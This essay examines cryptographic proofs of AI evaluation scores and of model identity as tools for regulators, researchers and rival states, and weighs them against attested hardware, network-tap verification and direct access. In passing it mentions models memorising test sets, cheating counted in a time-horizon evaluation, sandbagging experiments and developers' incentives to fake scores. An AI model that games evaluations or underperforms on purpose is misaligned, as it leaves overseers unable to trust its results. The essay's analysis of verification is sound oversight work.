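A proof of the score on suite X does not show that the suite measures the danger. South and colleagues concede that a proved result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Suppose the suite has 100 questions on each of ten pathogens. A model that answers 84 per cent correctly on one pathogen and 4 per cent on each of the others scores 12 per cent overall, although it may be close to expert level on that one pathogen. The developer could prove the ten separate scores with almost no extra computation, but someone has to think to ask for them.

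A proof can confirm only that a score of 12 per cent is below a threshold of 20 per cent. Registering the threshold before the run stops the developer from raising it afterwards, but it doesn't show that a model scoring 19 per cent would be safe.

### What regulators, researchers and states have now

Regulators mostly rely on the developers' own documents. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* points out that California and New York law requires developers to publish safety frameworks and system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks. New York's law does not take effect until January 2027. Readers of a system card have to take an evaluation result such as the 12 per cent on trust, and a proof would let them check it.

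Some regulators can investigate models themselves. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model through an API or to its source code. With that access, the Commission could rerun suite X, rewrite the prompts and try to get a score above 12 per cent. A proof of the original score would then add little, although proofs of live answers could help the Commission confirm that it was testing the model on sale.

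A proved score also doesn't show the Commission how much computation went into training the model. The AI Act uses that amount, with a threshold of about 10²⁵ operations, to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that enforcement depends on what developers report.

Other arrangements depend on outside people. Illinois has an audit law, and in September 2026 Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators from other organisations, which OpenAI pledged to match. Anthropic (2026) also argues that governments should require external evaluation and that at least one qualified evaluator should publish a review of each developer's tests and risk reports. An embedded evaluator can read failed transcripts, question the engineers and notice if the harness is poor. Readers then have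 to trust the evaluator, but the evaluator could include C(W) in the review so that anyone could later establish which model it covered.

Outside researchers usually have much less. They can buy access to a model through an interface, but the provider may change the model without telling them. South and colleagues mention concerns that OpenAI's models had gotten worse over time. If a researcher can't reproduce last year's result, the model may have changed, or the first result may have been luck.

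Statistical tests can compare today's answers with a reference sample, but Song notes that they fail when a provider substitutes the model in 20 per cent or fewer of its responses. If each answer came with a proof, researchers could publish the model's identifier with their results, and readers could check the transcripts without an account. The proofs wouldn't let anyone ask the model new questions after the provider withdrew it, though.

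Rival states may have only each other's statements to rely on. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that states might want to verify that powerful models are widely deployed only after an evaluation has found the risks manageable. Neither side is likely to give the other its model weights to check this.

### The case for proofs

Solberg compares four kinds of evidence about a model's output: trusted hardware, repeating the computation, statistical fingerprints and cryptographic proof. Only cryptographic proof rests on cryptographic assumptions alone, and anyone can check it later without the weights. For example, a court might examine a 2026 safety report in 2031, after the developer has deleted the model and the testing firm has closed. The court couldn't repeat the test and might have no good way to judge the firm's honesty, but it could still run the verifier on a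 stored proof.

The argument for cryptographic proofs is strongest for people with no power over the developer. A small country may be unable to compel a foreign company to give it access to a model, and a journalist can't. Both can check a published proof without trusting an evaluator whom the developer selected or paid.

Many supporters want to prove which version of a model is running, a narrower use than proving scores. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a May 2026 workshop about verifying AI development, describes considerable interest in this use and calls it feasible with current methods and commercially useful. An auditor could check whether a company is running the model that outsiders evaluated or a modified version to which the results no longer apply. Developers also have a reason to want this, because it could reveal tampering by an employee or intruder.

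Anthropic's published reasons for FlashProve are similar. Infobae lists four possible uses:

- confirming that the model an independent evaluator tested is the one on offer to the public;
- detecting a compromised server;
- showing that a particular model carried out a security analysis;
- helping regulators who allow companies to serve only approved models.

All four concern which model produced an answer. None requires proof of a benchmark score, so Anthropic's work is better evidence of demand for linking testing to deployment than of demand for proved scores.

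South and colleagues argue more directly for proofs in regulation. They give the example of a hospital using a model that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. The provider could answer at once and supply the proof later, so the hospital would have a record without waiting for each answer. This suits rules that require a company to show, perhaps years afterwards, which system it used.

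Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that verification tools for AI must exist before states begin negotiating, or a credible agreement won't be an option. They draw on the history of arms control, where nuclear and chemical weapons treaties have inspection systems but the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, does not. Two governments could agree on a set of evaluations and each prove its own model's score without handing over the weights.

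The weak point is that a government chooses which model to declare. It could prove a low score for a harmless model and keep a dangerous one in a data centre the other side doesn't know about. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to verify training instead. In their design, the trainer commits to the data, the architecture and the starting weights. Devices on the network cables record hashes of the traffic between machines, and an auditor asks for proofs of randomly chosen training steps.

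They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months and slow training by less than 10 per cent. The system doesn't exist yet, and its first design leaves out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training across several data centres. It would link W to an observed training run, which a proved evaluation can't do, but it would miss a run in a building with no recording devices.

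### The case against relying on them

Invented scores may not be the main problem. In April 2025, people online claimed that Meta had trained its Llama 4 models on test sets. According to ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*, Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, called this untrue and blamed the models' uneven quality on new installations that still needed fixing. New test questions could have settled the argument without cryptography, but a proof of the original scores couldn't have, because a model that has memorised the answers really does get those scores.

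The other large disagreements over scores have similar causes. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended on how METR counted cheating, and Astra's puzzle score depended on the harness. Proofs would have confirmed all the conflicting scores. They might have made a weak test look more authoritative, since an official could easily read "cryptographically proved" as "safe".

Advocates can answer that developers currently have little reason to invent a score, but that this could change. Volkswagen's engineers built software to cheat on emissions tests because the company couldn't sell its cars without passing them. If a law allowed the sale of a model only if it scored below 20 per cent, a developer whose model scored 21 would be under similar pressure to cheat. I find this argument persuasive, but it supports using proofs only where a score has legal or commercial consequences.

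A second objection is that a proof of a score gives outsiders too little access to the model. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that auditors need more than the ability to send prompts. With the weights, auditors can search for failures more efficiently, examine the model's activations and retrain it. They also need documents about how the developer built and tested the model. A proof that releases only a score gives outsiders less than ordinary interface access, because they can't send their own prompts.

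Experience since then supports the case for access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers several versions of the company's models, including ones without protections, and prototypes of safeguards before release. It reports that deeper access helped the testers find more sophisticated vulnerabilities. This is the company's own account, but it agrees with Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging experiments, where training the model was far more useful than reading its answers.

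Proofs would do harm if developers offered them instead of access. A regulator that can obtain both should put access first and use proofs to let others check the results. This objection is weaker where access is impossible, as it probably is between rival states.

The third objection is that attested hardware could give enough assurance sooner. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design, developed with the security company Pattern Labs, in which a security chip measures each stage of a machine's start-up. A key server releases the decryption keys only if the measurements match approved software. Anthropic designed this to protect weights and customers' data, but a similar system could attest that a machine had loaded particular weights and run a particular evaluation.

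Running the evaluation in a GPU's protected mode would add far less overhead than a cryptographic proof. Song cites measurements on an H100 GPU in which protected mode reduced throughput by 2.9 per cent with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4 per cent with one. Protected mode also works on the ordinary floating-point model, so nobody has to build and test an integer copy.

These protections require trust in more parties. Anthropic says that not all AI chips fully support them, and that for now it would depend on its computing providers for physical security. Song says that verifiers must also trust the chip maker's secret keys and firmware, and that attested GPUs don't help with models that run on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that only a handful of companies make the relevant hardware, and they expect chips designed for verification to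 take six to ten years.

Attested hardware looks like the better choice today for a domestic regulator that already trusts the chip maker, but it's a much worse choice for a government that suspects the chip maker of working with its rival.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes another alternative to proving the whole computation. Network taps capture evidence of what the hardware ran, and the verifier receives signed hashes instead of the confidential data. Repeating selected computations can then show whether the declared work matches the record. This may be practical sooner than proofs, but someone has to repeat those computations in a place that both sides trust with the confidential data.

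Anthropic has worked on attested hardware and cryptographic proofs while also calling for independent evaluators, which suggests it doesn't see one as a replacement for the other. An evaluator looks for the model's most dangerous behaviour, while a proof or attestation can show which model the evaluator examined.

### What an adopting body would have to supply

As of November 2026, no regulator appears to have asked a developer for a cryptographic proof of an evaluation score. ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* says that a regulator could require a company to prove, without revealing its weights or hardware, that it serves only approved models. Ticong reports that Anthropic has announced no plans to build FlashProve into its commercial Claude services. A regulator that wanted proved scores would have to provide several things that the proof software doesn't include.

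Regulators and outside researchers would first need a register of commitments. The rules that *A system overview* suggests for an international agreement are a useful starting point. Developers would commit to every checkpoint, its training data and the harnesses, and lodge these commitments with at least one independent body without revealing the contents. They would also need approval before using a system, even internally.

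To prevent backdating, several organisations could keep copies of the register and publish a daily hash of all the entries. If states shared a register, each would keep its own copy. Storage is a minor problem because a FlashProve commitment is only 6.5 megabytes, according to Help Net Security. Checking that developers have registered every required model is harder, and may require inspections or records from data centres.

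The body would also have to supply randomness for choosing tests, seeds and spot-checks. A national regulator could combine its own nonce with a public beacon's output from a time named in advance. Rival governments could use commit-and-reveal instead, provided their agreement specifies what happens if one refuses to reveal its number.

Someone must then audit the verifier. FlashProve comes with a fast verifier in C++ and a slow one in Lean, and the two agreed on every test proof. A regulator could run both and investigate any disagreement. Someone also has to check the Lean statements by hand, and Help Net Security reports that Anthropic supplies an interactive visualiser for this. The audit would also have to cover the translation into an integer model, the lookup tables and the grading rules, because a correct verifier would accept the result even if the agreed computation gave every answer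 a zero.

Because Anthropic doesn't maintain the FlashProve repository, the body would have to keep its own copies of the approved software and fix any faults. It should also store the proofs with their filing dates. If cryptographers find a way in 2035 to forge these proofs, new ones will be worthless, but those the body received in 2026 may still be credible.

Finally, the regulator needs a rule for missing proofs. It could adapt Song's proposed service policy, which includes public refusal rules, deadlines and an outage log. Song also sets a target for honest providers of at most one failure to produce a proof in 2²⁰ responses. At that rate, a 1,000-item suite has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of any failure, so counting a missing proof against the developer would rarely hurt an honest one. Current systems haven't been shown to meet this target in general use, so the regulator should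 let developers repair missing proofs with the original nonce until the deadline.

The same rule has to set who pays for proving a disputed answer. South and colleagues suggest that the challenger, the provider or the loser of the challenge could pay. Researchers with small budgets will make few challenges if challengers always pay, but if providers always pay, a competitor could overwhelm a provider with requests. A regulator could pay for a fixed number of random challenges each month, charge for extra ones, and refund the fee whenever the provider failed to produce a valid proof.
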